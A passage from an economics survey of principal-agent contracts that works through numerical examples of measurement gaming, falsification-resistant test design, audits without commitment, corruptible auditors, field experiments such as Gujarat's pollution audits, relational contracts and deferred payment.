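Gibbons shows that this rate depends on scale and alignment. If points are easy to earn, each should pay less. Alignment is the cosine of the angle θ between the directions (f₁, f₂) and (g₁, g₂). Scale does no harm because the principal can adjust the rate to offset it, but when alignment is poor, even the best rate achieves only cos²θ of the first-best gain, which is half in the example.

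The principal may compare scores with results and still miss the problem. At every rate of pay in the example, the score equals the value of the output, so the check looks perfect. Gibbons credits Baker with showing why correlation with value is a poor guide to whether a measure is good. For instance, a firm's accounting earnings and share price may move together because both follow the business cycle, but a bonus based on earnings still leads managers to neglect the long run.

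In Baker's original 1992 model, the agent learns how effort affects value and the score only after signing the contract, and the principal never learns this. Autor (2003), in *Monitoring, Measurement and Risk*, retells Baker's example with two equally likely situations. In the first, a unit of effort adds 10 to value and 5 to the score, and in the second it adds 5 to value and 10 to the score. The best rate of pay is still 0.8 per point, because effort is valuable in both situations, even though the score rewards it more where it adds less value. If effort e costs e²/2, the agent puts in 4 units in the first situation, where 10 would be efficient, and 8 in the second, where 5 would be. The average gain after the cost of effort is 20, compared with a first best of 31.25.

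Inspecting effort can fix this contract. In Autor's version, the principal pays for the average score that the observed effort would produce, then adjusts pay for the difference between that and the actual score. In the example, the agent gets 7.5 per unit of effort, plus 1 for every point by which the score falls short of 7.5 per unit, or minus 1 for every point above it. A unit of effort then earns what it is worth, either 10 or 5, which gives the first best. If the principal did not inspect effort, the agent would shirk.

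### Falsifying the result

Holmström and Milgrom mention a geography teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving her students answers to a state test. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt studied how common this kind of cheating was in Chicago's public schools. They searched test results from the third to seventh grades for classrooms where scores fluctuated unexpectedly and pupils' answers formed suspicious patterns.

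Jacob and Levitt estimate that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year. Relatively minor changes in incentives strongly affected how often cheating occurred. They warn in particular about "bright line rules", which resemble the threshold payments discussed earlier. In a follow-up, *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002), they applied the method, and the school system retested more than 100 classrooms under close supervision. Scores dropped sharply in the classrooms the method had flagged, while classrooms with large gains but no suspicious patterns kept their gains.

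In the running example, suppose the risk-neutral agent sees how the job turned out and can then make any job look as if it is worth 80, at a personal cost of 5. With a bonus of 15, an agent with a bad job falsifies the result and is left with 10. A good job is therefore worth only 5 more to the agent than a bad one, but inducing effort requires a difference of 15. A larger bonus does not widen the difference, because it raises the reward for falsifying by the same amount.

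Suppose the check catches one falsified job in four and the agent then gets nothing. With a bonus of 40, an agent who falsifies a bad job gets 0.75 × 40 − 5 = 25 on average. A good job is therefore worth 15 more to the agent than a bad one, so the agent works. Average pay is 37, compared with 10.5 when falsification is impossible. The principal can reduce it to 35.5 by also paying 25 for failed jobs that the agent doesn't falsify. The agent then gains nothing by falsifying, so the principal no longer has to cover the cost of faking results. The principal still gains from inducing effort, but most of the pay is rent.

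In 1989, Jeffrey Lacker and John Weinberg modeled two people who share risk, one of whom can misstate the outcome at a cost. That person will exaggerate if each extra unit of reported output pays more than it costs to fake, so a contract that prevents all falsification has to limit how steeply pay varies with the report. According to Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, Lacker and Weinberg found the best contracts that prevent falsification, but also showed that contracts that induce some falsification can outperform them.

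### Setting the bar when agents can cheat

Perez-Richet and Skreta ask how to design a pass-or-fail test when the agent wants approval whatever the true quality, and can secretly falsify that quality at a cost that rises with the size of the exaggeration. One of their examples is vehicle emissions testing, where manufacturers have installed "defeat devices" that make a car run cleaner during the test than on the road.

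Suppose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The buyer gains a job's quality minus 60 by approving it, so it wants to approve only jobs of at least 60. If each point of exaggeration costs the agent 1/20 of what approval is worth, the agent will exaggerate by as much as 20 points to get a job approved. Every job above 40 would therefore pass a bar of 60. If the buyer raises the bar to 80, it approves exactly the jobs it wants, although the agent has to exaggerate the quality of those between 60 and 80 to get them through. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification".

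When cheating takes less effort, some bad jobs can reach even the highest possible bar. The buyer then approves a few jobs below 60 at random, giving each just enough chance of approval without cheating to make cheating not worthwhile. When cheating takes even less effort, the buyer also has to reject some good jobs, because guaranteed approval would make cheating too tempting.

| Cost of a point of exaggeration, as a share of the value of approval | Bar | Approval rate for good jobs | Approval rate for jobs just below 60 | Buyer's average gain |
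|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 80 | 100% | 0% | 8.0 |
| 1/50 | 100 | 100% | 20% | 7.97 |
| 1/100 | 100 | 80% | 40% | 5.3 |

These tests are optimal if a large exaggeration is no harder to make all at once than in stages, and if overstating quality is generally harder than understating it. In the middle row, the buyer loses very little, but agents with good work exaggerate by 20 points on average, which uses up 40% of what approval is worth to them.

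If falsification takes no effort or money, the test is useless unless it can also detect falsification. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that a buyer who can see how much the agent has falsified should use more than two grades and discount each grade more as falsification increases. This helps most when falsification takes little effort or money.

The model takes quality as given, so it does not account for the effort behind it. A principal who also wants to encourage effort would have to consider that approving some bad jobs, or rejecting some good ones, reduces the agent's gain from doing good work.

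A demanding test can also lead to more manipulation. In Cetemen and Dilmé's *Dynamic Test Design* (2026), an employer watches a worker on probation who is either good or bad, and a bad worker can exert effort to imitate a good one. Imitation makes a pass possible and prevents a fail. If the test produces passes or fails too quickly, a bad worker gains by imitating and the test no longer separates the two types, so the employer has to keep it weak. This employer cares only about the worker's type, whereas a principal who just wanted the job done might be happy for a bad worker to imitate a good one.

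### Inspecting only one part of the work

Some neglect almost never shows up in output. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) models an agent who chooses how much effort to put in and, separately, whether to follow a safety procedure. Skipping the procedure usually does no harm but occasionally causes a disaster. The principal can pay for a random inspection, which reveals only whether the agent followed the procedure. The agent receives a share of output but loses it if a disaster occurs or an inspection finds a violation.

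Let T be the agent's average pay, c the cost of effort and s the cost of the procedure. If d is the chance of a disaster without the procedure and q the chance of an inspection, the agent is left with

T − c − s

by following the procedure, and

(1 − q)(1 − d)T − c

by skipping it. In the running example, suppose that the procedure costs 2 and skipping it causes a disaster 2% of the time. Without inspections, even an agent who receives all of the output, 64 on average, risks only 0.02 × 64 = 1.28 by skipping the procedure. That is less than 2, so no share is large enough to make the agent follow it.

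With a share of 18.75%, the smallest that got effort before, the principal would have to inspect 66% of jobs to deter the agent from skipping both the procedure and the effort. Raising the share to about 21.9% gives the agent more pay to lose, so inspecting about 12.5% of jobs is enough. If an inspection costs 10, the total cost of pay and inspections falls from about 18.6 to about 15.3.

Higher pay can replace some inspections even though the safety procedure adds nothing to ordinary output. Fallah and Jordan find that when inspections become more expensive, the principal inspects less and pays more. When the safety procedure becomes more expensive, the principal also pays more, but the best inspection rate can rise or fall. They treat a disaster as an infinite loss, so the principal never considers tolerating an unsafe agent.

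Fallah and Jordan also consider a principal with many agents and a limited number of inspectors. In their case study, the agents differ only in how expensive they are to inspect, and the principal may stop inspecting a large fraction of the expensive ones. An agent can therefore benefit from being expensive to inspect, which is worrying if the agent is a company that handles dangerous products.

### Remedies and their drawbacks

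An obvious response to gaming is to check more aspects of the work. In the example of thorough and superficial work, suppose the principal could also count the superficial work directly. Paying 7/3 per point and deducting 25/3 for each unit of superficial work would get 7 units of thorough work and 1 of superficial work, which is the first best. But this works only if the agent has no third way to raise the score and cannot disguise superficial work as something else. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) argues that paying more for an aspect the principal measures badly would lead to more gaming and a worse allocation of resources.

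The same paper proposes choosing a different agent. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) develops this idea for companies that pursue both profit and social impact. Profit is easier to measure, so rewarding it strongly would normally lead a manager to neglect impact. A manager who cares more about impact than the investors do would be less inclined to neglect it, so the company can reward profit more strongly. Such a manager is hard to find because anyone who wants the job has a reason to claim to care about impact.

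Holmström and Milgrom suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one agent, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weaker ones. This is hard to arrange when the easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure aspects belong to the same piece of work, such as the speed and care with which a contractor fits cupboards.

The principal can also weaken the incentives and accept less effort. In the example, paying 1 per point was much better than paying 2, but still lost half the possible gain. Weak incentives work best for agents who take some interest in the job.

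Finally, the principal can keep the criteria secret. Suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between two aspects of a job. After the work is done, the principal tosses a coin to choose one aspect and pays 10 for each hour's worth of results on it. An agent who puts all ten hours into one aspect gets 100 or nothing, while one who divides them equally gets 50 for certain. A risk-averse agent divides them equally. A risk-neutral agent has no reason to, and if one aspect is slightly easier, will spend all ten hours on it.

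Secrecy can also make a risk-averse agent's pay more uncertain, and the principal has to compensate them for that risk. It stops working once the agent learns or guesses what counts. The agent must also trust that the coin toss really decides the criterion, because a principal who chooses it after seeing the results can save money by picking the aspect on which the agent did worse.

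## Who checks, and whether the check can be believed

Khalil (1991), in *Essays on Information Gathering in Principal-Agent Contracts*, questions the assumption that a principal can bind itself to a policy of checking. Khalil's example is an employer who may sometimes phone customers to find out whether a sales representative has been doing the job, though the representative's contract typically doesn't specify how likely such a call is. A principal that can decide whether to check after the work is done will do so only if it expects the check to save more than it costs.

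### Checking without commitment

Suppose a check costs 5 in the running example, and the principal owes the agent 15 unless the job fails a check. A principal who can commit to checking checks every job and spends 15.5 on average, 10.5 on pay and 5 on checking. A principal who can't commit checks only when it saves money. If the agent is certain to work, three jobs in ten are bad, so a check saves 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 on average, less than it costs. The principal therefore doesn't check, and an agent who foresees this doesn't work.

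Raising the payment repairs the contract, because the principal then has more to save. At a payment of 16.67, a check saves 5 on average, exactly what it costs, so the principal is willing to make it. The chance of a check times the payment must still be at least 15 to get effort, so the principal has to check 90% of jobs. The total cost is

16.67 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.9) + 5 × 0.9 = 16.67

The inability to commit therefore costs the principal about 1.17 per job.

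When checks are more expensive, the principal may do better by tolerating some shirking. If a check costs 10, the payment has to be 33.3 to make checking worthwhile when the agent always works. The principal can instead pay 28.3 and check 53% of jobs, with the agent shirking about 9% of the time. Checking is still worthwhile at the lower payment because there is more bad work to find. After pay and checking, the principal keeps about 31.4 on average, compared with 30.7 if the agent always works.

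In *Auditing Without Commitment*, Khalil (1997) finds a similar trade-off between efficiency and noncompliance when only the agent knows the true cost. The principal can pay for an audit that reveals it. If the agent never lied, the principal would have no reason to audit, but without audits the agent would always claim that costs were high, so some lying and some auditing remain.

For example, suppose each unit costs the agent 1 or 2, with equal probability, and an audit costs 4. If an audit exposes a lie, the principal pays only the true cost and collects a fine of 10. An agent who claims high costs must make 10 units and receives 20. The principal gains 16 from exposing a liar, after paying for the audit, and loses 4 from auditing an honest agent. The principal is therefore willing to audit if an agent with low costs lies at least 25% of the time. If an agent who claims high costs must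 instead make 14 units for 28, the principal gains 20 from exposing a liar and is willing to audit if an agent with low costs lies at least 20% of the time.

This is why Khalil's principal orders more from a high-cost agent than it would if it knew the agent's cost. Larger orders also make lying more profitable, so the chance of an audit has to rise, from 50% to 58% in the example. If the principal could commit to auditing in advance, it would instead order less than if it knew the cost, to make lying less tempting, and it would audit less often.

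A second model in Khalil's dissertation deals with hidden effort. An agent who shirks always gets a bad outcome, an agent who works sometimes gets one through bad luck, and an inspection shows whether the agent worked. If the agent always worked, the principal would have no reason to inspect, so some shirking always remains. Higher pay after a bad outcome reduces shirking, because the principal then saves more by exposing a shirker. Suppose an inspection costs 5 and an agent who works has bad luck 30% of the time. The agent then works 91% of the time if the principal pays 20 after a bad outcome, and 97% if the principal pays 50. If effort is valuable enough, the principal may even pay more after a bad outcome than after a good one.

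Checking output has an advantage over inspecting effort here. In the running example, bad luck ruins some jobs even if the agent always works, so the principal still has a reason to check. An accurate inspection of effort would find no shirking if the agent always worked.

Early evidence can also hurt a principal who cannot commit. A free hint that a job is good makes a check less likely to save money, so the principal may skip it. An agent who can produce good hints without good work can then escape detection. The principal might be better off deciding whether to check before seeing any hint.

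### Giving the principal a reason to check

The simplest remedy may be to make skipping the check expensive. Suppose the contract pays 15 after a checked pass, nothing after a checked fail, and 15.5 if the principal doesn't check. Checking costs the principal 10.5 in expected pay plus 5 for the check, or 15.5 in total, the same as with commitment. Not checking also costs 15.5, so the principal is indifferent and will check every job. Paying slightly more than 15.5 for an unchecked job would remove the indifference.

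The same comparison shows why rare checks with very large prizes stop saving money. If a checked pass pays 1,500, checking a working agent's job costs 1,050 on average in pay alone, so the check is credible only if the contract pays more than that for an unchecked job.

Another remedy is to give the decision to someone else. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, studies a government that cannot commit to an income tax audit policy. The government can achieve the same welfare as with full commitment by putting a manager in charge of audits and paying the manager according to publicly observable totals. It cannot do as well by keeping control of the audits and committing to those totals directly.

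In a rough version for the running example, the principal would set aside 15 for every job, which goes to the agent after a pass and to the manager after a fail. The manager pays for each check and receives an extra 0.5, so a check brings in 4.5 + 0.5 = 5 on average, enough to cover its cost. The principal again spends 15.5 per job. But the manager now profits from failed jobs and may be tempted to fail good ones.

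A mediator can help by withholding information from the principal. In Pollrich (2017), *Mediated audits*, the agent reports privately to a mediator, who picks a contract at random with probabilities that may depend on the report. The principal sees the contract but not the report, so it cannot be sure what an audit would find. Pollrich shows that letting the agent choose directly from a menu of contracts generally works less well.

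### When the principal reports the result

All these schemes assume that the principal reports the result honestly. In the running example, a principal who can declare a fail without proof saves 15 each time, whatever the quality of the work. An agent who expects this has no reason to work.

The parties could agree that the principal always pays 15, either to the agent after a pass or to a charity after a fail. The principal then gains nothing by lying. But it pays 15 per job instead of 10.5, and it has no reason to spend money on a check, because the result doesn't change what it pays.

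They could also require the principal to return any work it rejects. A principal who rejects a job worth 80 to avoid paying 15 then loses 65. But the principal would also rather pay 15 and keep a job worth 40, so the agent gets the reward for any output of at least 40. That bar raises average pay from 10.5 to 13.5, as shown in the section on threshold payments. Under this requirement, the principal will honestly reject work only when it is worth less than its price, and that price may not be the best bar for encouraging effort.

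A principal may also hide an inspection result that favours the agent. Khalil's dissertation assumes that the principal can keep the outcome of an inspection private, so the agent expects to hear about it only when it reveals shirking. The principal therefore cannot use an inspection to reward an agent who worked hard but had bad luck. Dye's second look at poor results saves money partly by protecting such agents, so it would lose much of its value if the principal could suppress favourable evidence.

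### Hidden choices on both sides

A buyer can also skimp on the check without lying about the result. Baiman, Fischer and Rajan (2000), in *Information, Contracting, and Quality Costs*, model a supplier who spends money to prevent defects and a buyer who spends money to find them before resale. Both are risk-neutral, and neither can see how much care the other takes. An internal failure occurs when the product fails the buyer's test, and an external failure occurs when it fails after resale.

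They show that the parties can still reach the first best if the contract can depend on any of the following:

- The supplier's spending on prevention.
- The buyer's spending on testing, together with either kind of failure.
- Both kinds of failure.

An example shows why both kinds of failure are enough. Suppose a defect costs the buyer 10 if the buyer finds it and 100 if a customer does, and the efficient amount of testing catches 80% of defects. The average loss from a defect is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28. To give the supplier the right reason to prevent defects, each one should cost the supplier 28 on average. There are several ways to arrange this, but they have very different effects on the buyer:

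| What the supplier pays for | Charge | Buyer's gain from catching a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Every defect, whoever finds it | 28 | 90 |
| Only defects the buyer finds | 35 | 125 |
| Only defects customers find | 140 | −50 |

Catching a defect saves 90 in real losses. The buyer has the right incentive to test only when the supplier pays the same compensation wherever the defect turns up, because the buyer then has no reason to prefer one kind of failure. The buyer tests too much if the supplier pays only for defects the buyer finds, and is 50 better off letting a defect through if the supplier pays only for those that customers find.

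When the contract can also specify how much the buyer tests, a charge for either kind of failure is enough, because nobody has to worry about the charge's effect on testing. When it can specify prevention, no charge is necessary. The buyer bears all the losses from defects and therefore tests by the right amount. (The example assumes the supplier can afford the charges, which an agent with limited liability might not.)

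Baiman and colleagues then assume that the contract can't depend on these facts, and compare two ways of dealing with defects. If the contract can depend only on whether the buyer returns a product, the supplier spends too little on prevention and the buyer too much on testing, and the total cost of quality is higher than in the first best. But the losses from external failures may be lower, since the extra testing catches more defects.

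A system that lets a contract depend on the test result itself brings prevention closer to the efficient level but moves testing further from it. Product quality always improves, but a buyer considering such a system should count the cost of the extra testing before treating that improvement as a net gain.

### Certification instead of inspection

A supplier who expects the buyer to test the goods may test them first. *Vendor Certification and Appraisal* (Hwang, Radhakrishnan and Su, 2006) accounts for this in comparing two arrangements. Under appraisal, the buyer inspects the delivered units, pays for good ones and charges a penalty for defective ones. Under certification, the supplier obtains a quality certificate, such as ISO 9000, and the buyer pays for every unit. Both inspection and certification give only noisy evidence of the supplier's effort.

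Suppose careful production costs an extra 3 per unit and cuts the share of defective units from 30% to 10%. A penalty of 15 per defective unit then makes care just worthwhile, and the supplier pays 3 + 0.1 × 15 = 4.5 per unit on average. If the supplier can also test each unit perfectly for 1 and replace a defective one for 2, producing carelessly and replacing the defective units costs only 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.6, so the supplier stops taking care.

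The buyer still gets good units but may get them late, and Hwang and colleagues treat this delay as an indirect cost of the supplier's testing. To discourage such testing, the buyer must leave the supplier more profit than it could earn elsewhere. The buyer bears this extra cost only when the testing is effective. If the supplier's test caught just one defect in five, careless production with sorting would cost about 4.7, and the supplier would do better to take care.

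Better inspection technology can therefore make certification more attractive, which may help explain why the use of ISO 9000 grew while inspection was improving. The comparison depends on how much the delay costs the buyer. If it costs very little, a supplier who sorts units because that is easier than making them carefully may be doing what the buyer should want.

### Paying a third party to check

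Certification requires trusting the certifier, who may have reasons to please one side. In the running example, suppose the agent loses a payment of 15 if an auditor fails the job. The agent would pay the auditor up to 15 to pass it. If bribery is easy, the principal must offer the auditor 15 for failing it. The principal then saves nothing by discovering bad work, because the money it withholds from the agent goes to the auditor.

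A principal who cannot commit will never send the auditor if the auditor's reward adds to the usual cost of a check. Khalil and Lawarree (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, likewise find that an auditor whose independence is relatively easy to compromise can be "totally useless". Even very stiff penalties for fraud may not change this.

The auditor becomes useful again if bribery is expensive enough. For example, if half of any bribe is lost in concealing it, a reward of half the agent's payment keeps the auditor honest. If a check costs 5, the agent's payment must then rise to 33.3 for the principal's expected saving to cover it, because 0.3 × 33.3/2 = 5. This payment is still twice the 16.67 needed with an honest auditor. Khalil and Lawarree derive from this problem that independent external auditors are needed. In their model, bribery is expensive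 because someone may discover it later.

#### Milk testing in Vietnam

Sometimes the agent needs protection from the principal's check. *Impact of Third-party Contract Enforcement in Agricultural Markets* (Saenger, Torero and Qaim, 2014) studies small dairy farmers in Vietnam who sold milk to a large company under contract. A buyer that controls the test can understate quality and pay less, and farmers who expect this may invest less in their cows.

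The researchers gave randomly selected farmers the right to have the company's test results independently verified. These farmers used 12% more inputs than the others, and their output also rose significantly. This could have happened even if the company was honest, because farmers who suspected cheating would have had a reason to use fewer inputs, and the right to an independent test would have reassured them. Such a right can work even if farmers seldom use it, because a buyer who might face a second test has less to gain by lying.

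#### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. Under the existing system, plants could choose lenient auditors and often paid them less than it cost to take the readings, which suggests that auditors invented at least some of the numbers. This happened even though the official rules looked strict. The regulator could decertify an auditor for false reports, and no audit firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

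The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions and lasted two years. The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, compared with about 24,000 under the old system.
- Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
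- In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Repeat visits to plants under the old system showed how unreliable its audits were. For particulate air pollution, auditors reported that only 7% of readings were above the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% were. Auditors put 73% of readings just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

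The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants. The same audit firms reported more honestly under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement did not come only from choosing better auditors. Some false reporting remained. Auditors under the new system still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, while 14% of the repeat readings fell in that range.

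More honest reports also led plants to cut their emissions, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants released less water pollution. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so plants slightly above it had less reason to clean up. The average fall also depends on a few very high readings at plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme values shrinks it to 0.11–0.14 standard deviations.

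The experiment introduced most of the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts reinforce each other. A plant that can choose its auditor can reward leniency even with repeat visits, and a higher fee without repeat visits gives an auditor little reason to tell the truth.

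The colleges' repeat visits also check the auditors' work, which raises the question of who checks the colleges. The colleges were not allowed to audit these plants directly, so they had no customers to lose by reporting high readings. It seems easier to find a few independent organisations to recheck a 20% sample than to make every auditor independent.

### Promises about quality that nobody can prove

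The barber in the first section could not enforce a customer's promise to pay $50 for an especially good haircut, even though both could see its quality. But a customer who wants more good haircuts has a reason to keep the promise. *Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2003) studies self-enforcing agreements like this, which each party keeps because breaking them would damage the relationship.

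Suppose the principal in the running example offers the agent one job after another, and both see what each job is worth but neither can prove it. The principal promises to pay 15 for an output of 80. It nets 53.5 per job on average if it keeps the promise and 16 if it loses the agent's trust, so the relationship is worth 37.5 per future job to the principal.

Let δ be the chance that another job follows the current one, and ignore interest. The expected number of future jobs is δ/(1 − δ). If the agent would never work hard again after a broken promise, the principal pays the bonus as long as

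15 ≤ 37.5 × δ/(1 − δ)

This holds when δ is at least about 29%. If the agent withheld effort for only one job before forgiving the principal, δ would have to be at least 40%.

A larger bonus is harder to believe, because it increases the gain from breaking the promise today and reduces what the principal keeps from future jobs. For a general bonus b, the condition becomes b ≤ (48 − 0.7b) × δ/(1 − δ), so the largest believable bonus is 48δ/(1 − 0.3δ). An effort cost of up to 0.6 times the bonus is then low enough for the agent to work:

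| Chance of another job | Largest believable bonus | Highest effort cost it can cover |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| 50% | 28.2 | 16.9 |
| 90% | 59.2 | 35.5 |

Levin finds that the best self-enforcing contracts often keep the same simple form in every period. When effort is hidden, they have two levels of pay. The value of the relationship limits how much the principal can believably promise, as the cap on payments does in the section on threshold payments.

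The same reasoning can make a promise to check believable. In the first contract of this section, which paid 15 unless a check failed, skipping a check saved the principal only 0.5. If the agent would later find out and stop working, even a small chance of future jobs would be enough to deter the principal from skipping it. This may be why regulators who deal with the same firms for years can sometimes stick to an audit policy that a one-time buyer could not. The prospect of future jobs doesn't help if the agent never learns whether the check took place.

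Most contracts combine court enforcement with self-enforcement, as Watson (2021) notes in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*. Court enforcement can weaken self-enforcement. Suppose a verifiable check becomes available for 5, and the principal can commit to using it. After a broken promise, the parties could switch to a formal contract that leaves the principal with 48.5 per job instead of 16. Breaking the promise of 15 then costs the principal only 5 per future job, so the agent can believe the promise only if the chance of another job is at least 75%, up from 29%. If the chance is 50%, the principal has to use the formal contract from the start and earns 5 less per job than if the check were unavailable.

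## When to pay: deferred payment, interim reviews and repeated inspection

A principal who finds checks too expensive can delay payment and see whether anything goes wrong. Customers often discover faults by using the product, so waiting can replace a check. But an agent who is paid later will usually want higher pay.

### Waiting for defects to appear

Suppose in the running example customers expose half of the undiscovered bad jobs (those worth less than 80) each month, and anyone can verify a defect once it is exposed. The agent values a payment 5% less for each month of delay, while the principal doesn't mind when it pays. The principal promises a fixed sum after t months if no defect has appeared by then.

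Let s = 1/2^t be the share of bad jobs still undiscovered. An agent who works collects with probability 0.7 + 0.3s, and one who shirks with probability 0.1 + 0.9s. The difference is 0.6(1 − s), so the payment must be worth 15/(1 − s) to the agent at the start. Average pay is therefore

(0.7 + 0.3s) × 15/(1 − s) ÷ 0.95^t

| Months of waiting | Bad jobs still undiscovered | Payment if no defect appears | Average pay |
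|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 31.6 | 26.8 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 17.2 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 20.0 | 14.7 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 19.6 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 20.0 | 14.2 |
| 12 | 0.02% | 27.8 | 19.4 |

Waiting four months is best. Of the 14.1 that the principal then pays, 9 covers the cost of effort, 2.5 is rent and 2.6 makes up for the delay. With an immediate check, average pay is 10.5 plus the cost of the check, so waiting is cheaper if a check costs more than about 3.6.

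Deferral also avoids one of the commitment problems in the previous section, because the principal spends nothing to find the defects. But the agent must trust the principal to be solvent in four months and not to invent a defect when payment is due.

### Deferral or inspection

*Managing Opportunistic Supplier Product Adulteration* (Babich and Tang, 2012) compares three ways a manufacturer can discourage a supplier from using cheap or unsafe ingredients: paying later if customers have found nothing wrong, paying at once if the product passes an inspection, or combining the two. Babich and Tang find that deferred payment can deter adulteration completely, but inspection cannot. This fits the previous section, where inspections without commitment always left some shirking.

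They also find that one of the two simple methods always does as well as the combination. In the running example, combining them by waiting about two weeks and then checking only the jobs without a known defect would save the principal very little, at most about 0.04 per job.

Four factors determine which method is better in their model. One is the cost of inspection relative to its accuracy, and another is the gap in production cost between adulterated and pure products. The other two are easy to see in the running example:

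- **How fast defects appear, compared with the cost of delay.** If customers exposed only a tenth of the remaining bad jobs each month, the best wait would be a year and average pay would be 30.4. An immediate check would then be the better choice unless it cost about 20 or more.
- **The buyer's liability.** If each bad job that reached a customer did 10 worth of damage, waiting would cost another 3 per job. The principal would then be willing to pay up to about 6.6 for a check that caught bad jobs in time.

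Babich and Tang conclude that deferred payment is preferable when the threat of adulteration is low, either because the supplier has little to gain or because the consequences are mild. Deferred payment therefore seems a poor way to protect people from contaminated food or medicine, even if it would give the supplier the right incentives.

Lai and Rui (2015) let the buyer choose how much to order and allow a more general pattern of defect discovery. Whether the buyer should defer all or only part of the payment depends on how tempting adulteration is and how fast evidence accumulates. The buyer generally orders less than the first-best quantity under deferral and at least that quantity under inspection. Deferral generally does better than inspection when the market is small or the profit margin is low. Unlike Babich and Tang, they find that deferral and inspection can complement each other.

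### How long to wait

Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), in *Only Time Will Tell*, give a general rule for paying an agent who acts once and whose results emerge gradually. Waiting can't make the evidence of effort less informative, since the principal could ignore later news. As with a single check, the principal should pay a risk-neutral agent with limited liability only after the strongest evidence of effort, which here is a history with no defects.

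They measure the strength of this evidence by the bracket from the pay condition. If S_work and S_shirk are the chances that no defect has appeared by month t, it is

I(t) = 1 − S_shirk/S_work

The agent's pay must be worth c/I(t) at the start, where c is the cost of effort. The principal should keep waiting as long as I(t) grows faster than the cost of delay. In the example, each month of delay raises the necessary payment by 5.3%. I(t) grows by 9.9% in the fourth month but by only 4.7% in the fifth, so the principal should pay after four months.

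The rule changes when the agent has a good alternative. Suppose refusing the contract is worth 6.5 to the agent instead of zero. Pay must then be worth at least 15.5 at the start, however strong the evidence is. The principal does best to wait only two months, at an average cost of 17.2. Keeping the four-month wait and paying part of the money up front, so that the agent will accept the contract, would cost 18.1.

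Sometimes two payment dates are better than one. If customers discover some faults immediately and a safety test reveals others only a year later, the principal may want to pay something early, mainly so that the agent accepts the contract, and hold back the rest until after the test. Two dates are always enough if the agent is risk-neutral. Hoffmann and colleagues find that payments to a risk-averse agent should be spread over more dates, and that the performance needed to earn them should rise over time.

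Their 2019 working paper relates the theory to evidence that executives wait longer for their pay in firms that do more research and development. The theory can explain this if early results reveal little about a research decision and later ones, such as the outcome of a patent application, reveal much more. But these firms differ from others in many ways, so the pattern only weakly supports the theory.

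### Reviews before the end

On a long project, the agent keeps making decisions as evidence comes in. A principal could review progress partway through and let the result affect what happens next. Cetemen and colleagues model an employer who faces a cap on pay, and show that such a review is worthwhile only if the cap is tight.

Suppose the agent does two jobs from the running example in a row, and the check shows only whether each one is worth 80 (a pass). If there is no cap and no review, the principal can pay 37.5 if both jobs pass and nothing otherwise. The agent works on both, and total pay averages 18.4, compared with 21 when each job is rewarded separately. With a review after the first job, an agent who had failed it would know that he could no longer earn the payment and would stop working.

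Now suppose the principal can pay at most 29 in total. If the principal waits until the end, no contract can get effort on both jobs, because that requires a payment of at least 30. With a review, the principal can dismiss the agent without pay if the first job fails. If the first job passes, the agent continues to the second and receives 28.5 if it passes or 13.5 if it fails. Continuing is worth 15 to the agent after the cost of effort, which is just enough to make the agent work on the first job.

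The review helps because the principal has to leave the agent a rent of at least 1.5 on the second job anyway. Withholding that rent if the first job fails also motivates effort on the first job. The principal keeps 92 on average from the two jobs, even though it loses the second job 30% of the time. Without a review, it could get effort on only one job and would keep 69.5.

When the review gives a detailed score, Cetemen and colleagues find that the best contract needs at most four consequences. With a cap of 29, they would look like this in the example:

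| Consequence, from worst score to best | What the agent receives | Agent's gain after the cost of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Nothing | 0 |
| Continue under a tough standard | 15 for a second pass | 1.5 |
| Continue under an easy standard | 29 for a second pass, 14 otherwise | 15.5 |
| Stop with full pay | 29 at once | 29 |

The principal never needs to set a standard between the tough one and the easy one. After a high enough score, each extra unit of rent is worth more as a reward for past effort than it costs, so the principal gives as much rent as it can without losing the second job. After a lower score, it gives as little as it can. Stopping with full pay is the most generous reward, but the principal loses the remaining work, so stopping makes sense only when incentives are very scarce.

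If the agent can adjust effort from moment to moment, the easy standard has to be somewhat harder, or the agent could reduce effort for part of the second phase and still be likely to pass. The four consequences otherwise stay the same.

The best date for the review depends on how much evidence has built up and how much future work is left to use as a reward. A review very near the start always does harm in their main model, because the score then carries almost no information about effort. When the cap is tight, a review very near the end is also worse than a slightly earlier one. In one of their examples, a project lasts 1.5 units of time and the cap is just above the minimum needed without a review. The best review comes at 1.09, almost three-quarters of the way through, and raises the employer's payoff by about 23%. With a cap two and a half times as high, a review at any date lowers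 the payoff.

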